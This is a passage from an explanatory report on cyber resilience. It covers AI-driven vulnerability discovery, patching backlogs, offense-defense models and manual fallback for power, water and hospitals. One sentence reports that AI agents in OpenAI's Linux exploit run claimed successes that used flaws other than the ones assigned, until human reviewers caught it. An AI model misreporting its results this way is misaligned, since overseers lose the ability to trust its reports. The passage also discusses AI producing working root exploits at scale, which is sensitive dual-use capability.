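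Layers that work on different principles usually give more protection. Some nuclear plants have backup cooling pumps driven by electric motors and others driven by steam turbines, so a power failure should not stop both kinds. The two kinds can still share a weakness. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing that seals the pumps failed in both a motor-driven and a turbine-driven pump. The regulator found no similar case affecting both kinds between 2006 and 2020, so using different principles still seems to help a lot. The same reasoning supports adding the key switch on a water plant's controller when the other layers all rely on passwords.

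People are also a shared cause of failure. A maintenance crew that misunderstands one generator will probably misunderstand the one beside it. Keeping equipment and crews apart may reduce this risk. The regulator reviewed 341 common-cause failures at American nuclear plants from 1989 to 2021 and found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. The review was preliminary, and its database records failures one unit at a time, so it could miss some connections between failures in different units.

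Knight and Leveson concluded from their students' programs that relying on chance to make versions different may not work, so designers should look for causes that could defeat several versions and change the designs to remove them. Similarly, an operator can ask what single failure would disable any two layers. It might be a power cut, a compromised administrator's account or an unchecked assumption that turns out to be false. Red teams are well placed to look for such failures if the operator lets them attack the whole system rather than one layer at a time.

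### What difference costs

Writing N independent versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). For decades this expense mostly confined N-version programming to safety-critical systems. Knight and Leveson's students spent an average of nearly 48 hours each on one fairly short program. AI agents can now write dozens of versions for far less, but the cheapest approach, having one model write them all, also produces the least independent versions.

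The price of physical equipment has not fallen in the same way. A utility with two kinds of pump needs two sets of spare parts and staff who can repair both. Each added component can also break, and Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can make a system less reliable overall.

Added layers can also increase false alarms. If three filters each block 5% of legitimate requests and their mistakes are independent, together they block about 14%. Three identical filters would still block only 5%, so the independence that improves protection also makes the system more annoying to use. Operators may accept this if the system can stop safely. Swedish State Railways ran two separately written signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever the two disagreed. Delaying a train is better than risking a collision, but a hospital cannot shut down whenever two systems disagree.

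AI development techniques that avoid the most common failure modes tend to sacrifice more capability. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be less capable than conventional models for the foreseeable future. They doubt that competing companies would accept the loss, but suggest that publicly funded projects might. Their pairing of debate with representation engineering would probably sacrifice less capability, if somebody can make it work.

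Few operators can afford to duplicate everything. Knight and Leveson thought designers were more likely to separate out the most critical functions and protect only those with several versions. A water utility could likewise fit hand-operated valves and a separate pressure alarm where a failure would cut off the whole town, and use ordinary controls elsewhere.

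## Can defenders fix software flaws faster than attackers use them?

Layers of defence that look separate often run on the same software, so one flaw can defeat several of them at once. Linux, for example, runs cloud servers, supercomputers and Android phones. Fixing a flaw in it means discovering the flaw, checking that it is real, disclosing it to the software's maintainers, writing a patch and installing the patch on every affected machine. AI has made discovery much faster, but the other steps still depend largely on people and now account for most of the delay.

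### From discovery to installation

The fullest public record of this process comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had held back from the public for fear of misuse, to look for flaws in their own code. It also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the scan had found 23,019 candidate flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical severity.

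Six security firms, with some help from Anthropic's staff, had assessed 1,752 of the serious candidates. They judged 90.6% of these valid but only 62.4% serious. Anthropic had disclosed 530 serious flaws to maintainers and had another 827 confirmed ones left to disclose. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or about one in seven.

Checking is slow because a reviewer has to reproduce the problem, rate it again, look for an existing fix and write a report. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports a warning from the software company Echo that the reviewers probably did not receive a random sample, so their results may make the model look better than it is. Mythos was worse at judging severity. It rated eight of the first 27 flaws to receive official identifiers as critical, but later scoring upheld only one of those ratings. One of the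 downgraded flaws required the attacker to already have a privileged credential, the kind of condition that is hard to see in source code.

Anthropic gave three reasons why so few patches had appeared. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days that finders customarily allow before they publish a flaw. Some had probably issued patches without announcing them. Many were also overloaded, partly by poor AI-written reports from other people, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down. The first two reasons imply that the number of patches would rise with time, but overload could get worse as more models like Mythos appear.

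Companies then have to install the finished patch. The security company Tuskira estimated that a typical large company installs a fix three to five months after the flaw is privately reported, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). Maintainers usually acknowledged a report within about five hours, so nearly all of the delay came later. Companies commonly spend two to six weeks testing a patch to an ordinary software package, because a patch can break something that used to work.

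Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, puts the average time to install a patch at 55 days, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). In October 2026, Linux's developers fixed a flaw that an attacker could reach over the internet without logging in. Two widely used versions of Linux, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still vulnerable at the end of the month, and Hackaday reported that somebody was already scanning for exposed servers.

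### Glasswing after seven months

Outsiders had trouble checking Anthropic's early figures. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, though one of his readers pointed out that this claim is also difficult to establish without the missing data.

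Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has repeatedly reviewed the ledger in which Anthropic lists individual findings. His *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that 202 flaws had been marked as fixed by early September. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the total at 217 by 2 November, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in between. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

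The ledger probably understates the number of repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts every flaw that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied to the report. The dashboard showed 629 patches. The table shows both counts.

| Flaws in open-source code | 22 May 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
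| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | not available | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |

Maintainers were still fixing flaws, but they were far behind. More than half of the reports in the November total were added to the ledger after early September, so many maintainers still had time left in the 90-day window. But the window cannot explain the whole backlog. Even if all 629 patches were for the roughly 2,300 flaws reported by September, nearly three-quarters of those flaws were still open eight weeks later.

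Some of the reports may not need a patch. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had assessed 34 and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic now reports that 94.2% of reviewed findings are valid, but Cornelißen notes that this figure covers only about 17% of the total and counts duplicates as valid. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for everything. These maintainers get the reports sooner but have to check them themselves.

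The open-source scan is also the smaller part of Glasswing. Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Nobody outside those companies can tell how many they have fixed.

### Fixing one's own code

Firms seem to fix flaws much faster when they own the code they scan. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that runs on a weaker Anthropic model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to ownership. A company can tell its own engineers to fix a flaw, while an outsider has to wait for a maintainer, who is often an unpaid volunteer.

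OpenAI's experience with its own systems was similar. The company reported that it assigned more than 250 people to an urgent search and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. AI agents wrote all the patches, and the company later withdrew only 0.53% of them. Owning the code shortens the wait for a patch, but someone still has to install it, and follow-up checks showed that some patches engineers had accepted into the code were not yet running on all of the company's machines.

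AI could relieve maintainers in the same way if its patches were reliable. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested this with six complex flaws and two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behaviour. Few patches met both conditions. Some fixed only part of the vulnerable code, and others passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw.

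These results are hard to compare with OpenAI's. The six flaws were unusually difficult, and both developers have since released stronger models. But a low withdrawal rate is mainly evidence that patches did not break anything, because a company has no obvious reason to withdraw an incomplete patch that causes no visible problems. The same caution applies to Codex Security, an OpenAI product that has scanned 30,000 codebases. More than 500,000 of its findings count as fixed, but software made that judgement automatically, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them*.

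### How many flaws remain?

The backlog would be easier to accept if it were finite. When Glasswing began, Ed Skoudis, president of the SANS Technology Institute, hoped that defenders could "drain the swamp of vulnerabilities" before attackers had a comparable model, according to IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers* (2026). Whether they can do so depends on how many flaws there are.

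One way to estimate the total comes from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, biologists mark one catch, release it and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Two independent searches of the same program can serve as the two catches. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m flaws appear in both, the estimated total N is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one search of a program finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 10 flaws appear in both. The second search found 10 of the first 60, or one in six. If it also found one in six of the other flaws, its 50 are one-sixth of the total, so the program has about 300. Together the searches found 100 different flaws (60 + 50 − 10), so about 200 remain undiscovered.

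The estimate is too low when some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, each with a 50% chance of being found in any one search, and 900 difficult flaws, each with a 1% chance. Two searches would find about 59 flaws each, with about 25 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula would then give a total of about 139, although the program has 1,000. Searchers who keep finding the same flaws may therefore conclude that they have nearly finished when most of the difficult ones remain.

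An estimate of the total number of flaws based on the overlap between two searches is too high when the searches look for different things. Help Net Security reported that Unit 42 used an AI system called NOVA to search 3,915 open-source projects and counted 14,090 flaws, of which only 85 matched anything in the public record. The small overlap could mean that the supply of flaws is enormous, or that earlier searches missed these flaws because they were looking for other kinds. Only 8% of NOVA's findings were of the kinds that older automated tools handle well. Unit 42 has not named the projects, so no one else can check.

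Searches that use similar AI models should find more of the same flaws. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, have several times seen AI tools find a flaw that another researcher then found independently. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). In Anthropic's ledger, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months.

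When different searchers tend to find the same flaws, the supply is easier to exhaust, but a secret flaw is more dangerous because an attacker is more likely to find it too. Anthropic therefore decided to cut the time it allows for fixing serious flaws from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, plans to reach 30 days a year later (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, 2026). OpenAI, by contrast, set no fixed deadline by default in 2025 (*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025). A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow vendors, but it also means publishing more flaws before overloaded volunteers have fixed them.

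### Sparse or dense?

Security researchers were debating how many flaws software contains long before AI could search for them. If flaws are sparse, each repair removes a meaningful share of what attackers could find, but if they are dense, an attacker who loses one finds another, and a lot of repair work provides little protection.

Eric Rescorla made the pessimistic case in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). He examined public records of flaws and could not rule out that people kept finding them in a given program at a constant rate for years. If so, finding and patching flaws had hardly reduced the number left. Since disclosing a flaw also tells attackers about it, finding and disclosing flaws might not reduce the total harm.

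Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found more encouraging evidence in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of the OpenBSD operating system. They followed 15 versions over seven and a half years and separated flaws in old code from flaws that later changes had introduced. Reports of the old flaws became less frequent, but slowly. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws reported during the study. OpenBSD may also be a favourable case, because its developers take particular care over security and audit old code more than most do.

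*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 exploits, or working methods of using a flaw, from attackers' own collections. Most were for zero-days. The flaws stayed undisclosed for 6.9 years on average, and in a typical year other people found and disclosed only about 5.7% of those in a collection. Defenders rarely found the flaws that attackers held, perhaps because flaws were numerous, or because they were few but nobody was searching very hard. It is hard to tell which from the study.

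AI lets people search harder for software flaws. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, the run produced working exploits and patches for 948 distinct flaws and cost about $1.2 million. Each exploit would give an ordinary user full control of a machine. An attacker would first need some access to that machine, so attackers usually use such flaws in the second stage of a break-in.

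AI agents first picked out the 7% of the Linux kernel's code that seemed most relevant to security. Within 12 hours they had 2,308 candidate flaws, and they then reproduced 1,724 of them in isolated test machines, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI's researchers review every exploit and patch before the company sends anything to the maintainers.

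The number of flaws found depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 such exploits in July for about $514,000, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*. Three months later, the newer model produced nearly six times as many at about two-fifths of the cost per exploit. A program that one model has searched thoroughly may still contain many flaws that the next model can find, so removing all the findable flaws, if that is possible, has to be repeated with each generation of models.

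The scan might also have shown how often separate searches find the same flaws, but accounts of it conflict. When the work ended after ten days, Linux developers had patched or prepared patches for 104 privilege flaws, and people were publicly discussing another 299. Help Net Security counts the 299 among the 948, which would suggest that other people were already finding many of the same flaws. Hackaday describes them as additional, which would suggest a much larger supply of flaws.

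### Attack first, defence later

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) models what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in finding software flaws. In the model, the extra investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later on. When neither side has searched much, a flaw the attacker finds is probably one the defender missed. Once both have searched almost everywhere, the defender has already found nearly every flaw the attacker finds.

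In a simplified model, the number of flaws an attacker can use rises and then falls as both sides get better at finding them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds a share q of them, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it. The attacker can then use 100 × q × (1 − q) flaws. That is nine flaws when each side finds 10%, 25 when each finds 50%, nine when each finds 90%, and about one when each finds 99%.

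The favourable outcome depends on the defender fixing flaws as well as finding them. If each side finds a share q of 100 flaws and the defender fixes only a share f of what it finds, the attacker can use 100 × q × (1 − fq) flaws. When f is below one half, that number keeps rising as both sides search more thoroughly, so more discovery leaves the defender worse off. By May, maintainers had patched one in seven of the disclosed serious flaws. With f at that level, an attacker would have about 78 usable flaws when each side finds 90%.

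That is too gloomy as a forecast, because the May figure excludes many patches that came later. This version of the calculation also leaves out some of defenders' advantages. They can start earlier with better models, they can see code that attackers cannot, and because the two searches overlap, a defender's repairs cover more of what the attacker would find. But the calculation suggests that defenders who can already find more flaws than they fix should spend additional money on fixing. Anthropic similarly expects a risky interim period, with fast discovery and slow patching, before software becomes much safer.

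### Removing whole classes of flaw

Patching fixes flaws one at a time. A more lasting approach is to make a whole class of flaw impossible, so defenders don't have to count how many are left.

Memory errors are the usual example. In the older languages C and C++, a program can read or write memory it should not touch, and attackers can use these errors to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Go prevent most of them through checks made before or while the program runs. For code that stays within the language's safety rules, this protection is close to a hard barrier, and it does not depend on an engineer noticing each mistake.

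Defenders may not need to replace millions of lines of old code, which would be very expensive. Google wrote more of the new code for Android in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code in place. It reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024. People find and fix flaws in old code over time, much as Ozment and Schechter observed in OpenBSD, so the main thing is to stop adding new ones.

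In formal verification, engineers write down exactly what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the code does it, with a computer checking each step. Gerwin Klein and colleagues did this in *seL4* (2009) for an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. Linux, by comparison, has more than 40 million lines. AI should make proofs much less work, but somebody still has to decide which small, critical parts to prove and what exactly to prove about them.

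That decision matters because many flaws are not memory errors. In Unit 42's search, memory and calculation errors made up only 4% of the findings. More typically, a program checked who a user was but not whether that user was allowed to do what they asked. Rust would not prevent this, and a proof would only if the engineers had written the missing rule into the specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such flaws as violations of the implicit rules for how software should work, which is also why automated tools rarely catch them. Memory safety still matters a great deal for operating systems and industrial devices, since NOVA's findings in C and C++ were mostly memory errors.

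Defenders can also delete code or make it unreachable. Anthropic used Claude to examine 25 open-source projects for code that attackers could reach unnecessarily, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. After Anthropic shared its findings, OpenSSH's developers made about 20% of the code unreachable to anyone who had not logged in. TechSpot (2026) reported that Linux's maintainers removed some old drivers and an entire subsystem that had contained dozens of recorded flaws. Such changes protect even against flaws that nobody has found yet.

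RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) calls for structural work of this kind on the software behind essential services. It proposes four-to-six-week rounds of expert meetings to turn the findings of projects such as Glasswing into guidance for operators. Operators will still face a delay in installing the redesigned software, but they will have to go through that delay less often.

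### Why attackers use so few flaws

In mid-November, Hackaday put the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 at roughly 95,000. That is about twice the 2025 total, but attackers have used few of the 2026 flaws. VulnCheck puts the share near 1.4%, the French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. CISA's narrower list of exploited flaws had gained only about 200 of the year's flaws, according to Hackaday. Of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck could credit to Anthropic, attackers had used two.

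In August, Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year, and took this as a sign of hype. That is hard to reconcile with a steady exploited share of 1.4%, because if the number of flaws doubles and the share stays the same, the number exploited also doubles. The two figures may cover different periods or count exploitation differently. Either way, attackers are exploiting only a small fraction of the new flaws.

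Part of the explanation is that recorded flaws have often been fixed. Microsoft issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026. Each one added to the apparent surge in flaws but made customers safer once they installed it. Attackers also have easier methods, such as looking for controllers left open to the internet, as they did at American water plants in July.

The low share may also understate the risk. Investigators count only the attacks they notice, and the RAND study suggests that a careful attacker can keep a flaw secret for years. The share also counts a flaw in an obscure program the same as a flaw in Linux, however many victims each has. Most importantly, it reflects attackers' choices when working exploits were expensive. Competitions have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for the kind of exploit that OpenAI's model produced for an average of $1,279. If attackers get similar models, they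 could afford to use many flaws they now ignore.

For most operators, known exploitation is still a sensible guide to which patches to install first. A hospital that cannot test a thousand patches a month can at least start with the flaws on CISA's list, though it may have to act quickly. When attackers began using a flaw in OpenSSH in November, CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it. An office with a well-run network might meet that deadline, but a utility whose controllers no longer receive patches would have to protect them another way.

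## What keeps power, water and hospitals running after a break-in?

Operational technology takes much longer to patch than an office laptop. Installing a patch on a controller usually means restarting it, and a plant that runs day and night can seldom stop, so engineers wait for scheduled downtime. If a plant shuts for maintenance once a year and patches come out at random times, the average wait is six months. The manufacturer may also need to approve the patch first, because a bad one can damage machinery or injure someone. Controllers often stay in service for decades, so many outlast their manufacturer's support.

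Operators therefore need defences that still work once an attacker is inside. CISA launched CI Fortify in May 2026 to help operators of critical infrastructure prepare for this. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it tells them to assume that in a conflict their outside connections will be unreliable and attackers will have some access to their control networks. Matthew Rogers, CISA's lead for industrial control systems, said the initiative is about what to do when cybersecurity fails (DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026)).

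### Restoring power by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. It was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power cut. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, reconstructs the attack. The intruders entered the office networks through infected email attachments, stole passwords and used them to reach the control networks, which they may have explored for six months or more. Then they used the companies' own control software to open breakers, disconnecting 30 substations at one company, Kyivoblenergo.

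The attackers had also prepared to slow the recovery, and much of the attack targeted redundancy. They wiped computers and permanently disabled devices that connected the control centres to the substations. They scheduled backup power supplies to shut off, and they flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages.

Staff switched to manual operation, which the attackers could not block remotely. *Lessons Learned from the Power Outage in Ukraine* (Kessler, 2016) reports that most customers had power again in less than six hours and that Kyivoblenergo's substations were back after three. The control systems took much longer to recover, and two months later the companies were still running their networks with restrictions.

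SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and a small share of the country's customers lost power. They warned that the same methods would work elsewhere, though the results might differ.

### Containing the intruder

Better segmentation would have made the Ukrainian attack harder. The remote connection from the office networks to the control networks apparently required only a password, so a stolen password was enough to get in. SANS and E-ISAC recommend closing every such connection that has no good reason to exist and requiring a second proof of identity on the rest.

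Another suggestion is to divide authority within the control network. If one workstation can operate only the eastern breakers and another only the western ones, an intruder who takes over the first can black out the east but not the west. A capable adversary might instead send commands straight to the equipment, so the equipment should also check where its commands come from.

Isolation goes further than segmentation, because the operator disconnects the vital systems from everything else and keeps them running. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) set out this approach before the American initiative of the same name. In July 2026 the directorate, which is Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published a more detailed guide with CISA and other partners. The guide from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gives the example of a fictional electricity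 transmission company that disconnects in five steps as the threat grows:

1. It stops remote workers from reaching the control systems.
2. It stops staff on its own premises from reaching them remotely.
3. It cuts all links between the control systems and other networks.
4. It cuts the less important links between its control systems and those of other organisations.
5. It isolates the vital systems completely.

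A control room may depend on the office network to check logins, set clocks or store backups, and its operators may discover this only after disconnecting it. The directorate therefore tells operators to find and remove such dependencies before they need to disconnect. It also recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, since a test of one may miss a dependency that involves several. Operators should keep a paper copy of the plan.

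CISA wants operators to be able to provide essential services in isolation for weeks or months, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict*. But an isolated system misses patches, and outside specialists can no longer monitor it. Staff have to move data in and out on removable drives, which can carry malware. Isolation also doesn't stop malware that is already inside and set to act at a certain time. Complete isolation may be impossible for a utility whose pumping stations are spread over a large area, because the sites communicate through a telephone company. The directorate advises such operators to encrypt the traffic and treat the carrier as potentially hostile.

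The guidance is voluntary, but Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* points out that operators will find it hard to ignore after an incident. The law firm's clients may then have to explain to a court or regulator why they had no plan.

### Backups that fail together

The other half of CI Fortify is recovery, which the American Hospital Association (2026) summarises as documenting systems, backing up critical files, and practising how to replace systems or switch to manual ones. An attacker who controls a network can usually erase any backup connected to it, so at least one copy should be offline. SANS and E-ISAC add that engineers should store a digital fingerprint with each copy of their software so they can check later that nobody has altered it. They also advise companies to work out how many spare devices they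 would need if attackers destroyed the ones in service, as happened in Ukraine.

A backup can still be useless if whatever disables the main system disables it too. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. About 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to Microsoft figures in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Hospitals cancelled surgeries, airlines grounded planes and emergency call centres went down for hours, as Communications of the ACM recounts. No attacker was involved, and the operators had installed Falcon to harden their systems.

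CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the update got through several layers of testing. A new kind of detection rule had 21 fields, but the program that applied the rules received only 20 values. The tests missed the mismatch because every test rule accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never read it. The tool that checked new rules was also written as if all 21 values would be supplied. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released the first rule that needed the 21st value. The program tried to read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. Running more of the same tests would not have caught the error.

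CrowdStrike also sent the update to all its customers at once. If it had started with a small group, it would have seen the first crashes and could have stopped. It has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive updates.

There is little direct evidence of what happened to companies' spare systems. The blogger nickstanley574 (2024) relays an acquaintance's account of an employer that switched to its backup environment, which also crashed because it too ran CrowdStrike's software. The story is second-hand but consistent with how the update was distributed. The faulty update was available for 78 minutes, and any Windows machine that was online and running a recent version of Falcon could receive it. A spare running in parallel was therefore exposed, while one that was switched off would have been safe. A second identical server protects against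 a broken disk but not against a bad update, which is the kind of shared cause that the beta-factor model represents with b.

### Spares that kept working

The CrowdStrike update crashed about 60% of some 14,500 devices at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hospitals coped. In the preceding months, ECU Health had given clinical staff mobile phones for communication and patient care. Many of the phones still worked, so staff could use them to give out medication even when the nearby workstations were down. ECU Health hadn't bought the phones to guard against such a failure, but they were a better backup than extra Windows workstations, which the same update could have crashed.

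The update happened to arrive just after midnight, when many of the servers that deliver the medical records system were not in use, so the system stayed up. Those servers are also designed to load a clean copy of their software every time they restart, so once CrowdStrike had withdrawn the update, a restart repaired them. Staff had to repair another 729 devices by hand. ECU Health recovered most of its devices within a day, but Dennis and colleagues are describing their own employer, and other hospitals may have fared worse.

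The wider effect on hospitals is disputed. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, detected by scanning their networks from the internet. The researchers judged that 239 of the affected services, such as access to scans and fetal monitoring, dealt directly with patients. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. CrowdStrike called the study "junk science", according to Digital Health Insights, because the researchers had not checked which systems ran Windows or Falcon and had not allowed for an unrelated failure of Microsoft's cloud service. That is a good reason not to blame CrowdStrike for every disruption, but failures in one type of connection to medical records rose from an average of six a day to 128 on the day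 of the outage, so something clearly went wrong on a large scale.

Airlines provide a rough comparison. Fortune (2024) reported that Southwest and Alaska, which did not use CrowdStrike, had relatively few cancellations. Delta's chief executive said in an interview reported by Michigan Public (2024) that his airline relied heavily on both CrowdStrike and Microsoft and had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Southwest and Alaska were not necessarily better prepared, and might have been stranded if their own security supplier had made the same mistake. Travellers as a group are safer when airlines use different suppliers, because some planes keep flying, but to protect itself an airline needs variety within its own systems.

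Britain's financial regulator reports that some firms considered buying devices with different operating systems after the outage, and it suggests releasing updates to one group of users at a time (FCA's *CrowdStrike outage*). Phased updates are probably better for a small operator. They delay updates for some users, but a second operating system needs its own maintenance and expertise.

The tools for repairing a system also need to be independent of it. When Facebook's network went down for six to seven hours in October 2021, its engineers could not reach the internal recovery systems because these ran on the failed network. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) attributes this to a lack of separate channels to the equipment. The joint isolation guide similarly recommends managing backup generators and power supplies only from the most critical network. In Ukraine, the attackers could schedule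 an outage of the backup power because they could reach it remotely.

AI could make such shared failures more common. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that if one or a few AI systems defend most organisations, those organisations may all have the same weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same risk within one organisation that uses a single model to write, protect and test its software. The 2025 paper notes that a few companies already dominate the security market, and suggests that telling AI systems to vary their methods might be enough to reduce the problem. This is worth testing before relying on it, because programs written by the same model have shown little variety so far.

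### Surviving the loss of any one component

Electricity grids apply redundancy more systematically than most infrastructure. Under a rule that engineers call N−1, a high-voltage grid must be able to lose any one component, such as a line, a transformer or a generator, without overloading the rest or cutting off customers on a large scale. Suppose that three identical lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, supply a city. The operators may send at most 200 megawatts through them in total, so that any two can take over the load of the third. More generally, n identical lines of capacity C can safely carry

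(n − 1) × C

After losing a line, operators have to rearrange the flows so the grid can survive another loss. With two lines left in the example, the safe limit falls to 100 megawatts, and they must find the rest of the power elsewhere or reduce demand.

The rule works well against random equipment failures, because two large components seldom fail so close together that operators have no time to adjust. It is much weaker against an attacker who can choose what fails and when. Checking every combination of failures is impractical, since a grid with 10,000 components has about 50 million possible pairs and 167 billion sets of three. Planners do study some multiple failures, such as the loss of two lines on the same tower, but they choose them mainly because of known physical causes. They may miss components that an attacker could disable together because they share a password or a software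 supplier.

The attackers in Ukraine disconnected 30 substations at one company alone. These were on local distribution networks, which the rule often does not cover, but the same method could in principle open many breakers on a transmission grid. SANS and E-ISAC suggest extending the engineers' habit to the control computers by modelling what would happen if part of the network failed and preparing for it. They also advise making sure the system can run as separate islands that operators can restore one at a time.

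Water utilities and hospitals can apply the same test on a smaller scale. A town with two wells can still supply water if one pump fails, but it may lose both pumps if one controller runs them.

### Recent attacks that did limited damage

The clearest recent success for local, manual control came in December 2025, when attackers locked about 1,000 systems at Romania's national water authority and left a ransom note. Although the attack disabled offices, teiss reports that water operations continued normally. Staff on site ran the dams and other structures, and dispatch centres coordinated them by voice. Working by hand was already the authority's normal practice, so it did not have to improvise a fallback.

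A more aggressive attack struck Poland on 29 December 2025, during freezing weather. The attackers targeted more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national cybersecurity response team. Their only aim was destruction. They cut communications with the farms, but electricity and heat kept flowing. It helps if a wind farm can keep generating without instructions from a control centre.

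The attackers did shut down the steam turbine and water treatment system at a smaller heat and power plant, which serves 50,000 residents, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed in August. They were first active at a wind farm and reached the plant through a private mobile network, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. An intruder at one site can therefore use a network to reach another even if that network is closed to the public.

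These cases are only indirect evidence about AI-enabled attacks, because neither is known to have depended on AI. The Romanian attackers locked files with an encryption feature built into Windows. The best-documented case with AI is the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility, where the boundary around the control systems appears to have held. Manual valves and separate networks should work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the malicious software. AI is more likely to change how many sites an attacker can study and strike at once.

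### Long outages, many sites and few trained staff

Manual operation usually gets an organisation through hours or days. When an attack forces a hospital to work without its computers, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average and costs about $10 million, according to figures that Dennis and colleagues cite. Paper cannot replace every system. After a ransomware attack on the hospital in Dax, France, staff could no longer verify which instruments were sterile, so they cancelled operations. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* also describes failures of networked blood fridges, door locks and systems for tracking which patient is in which bed, which a hospital may not have planned for even if it has rehearsed writing prescriptions by hand.

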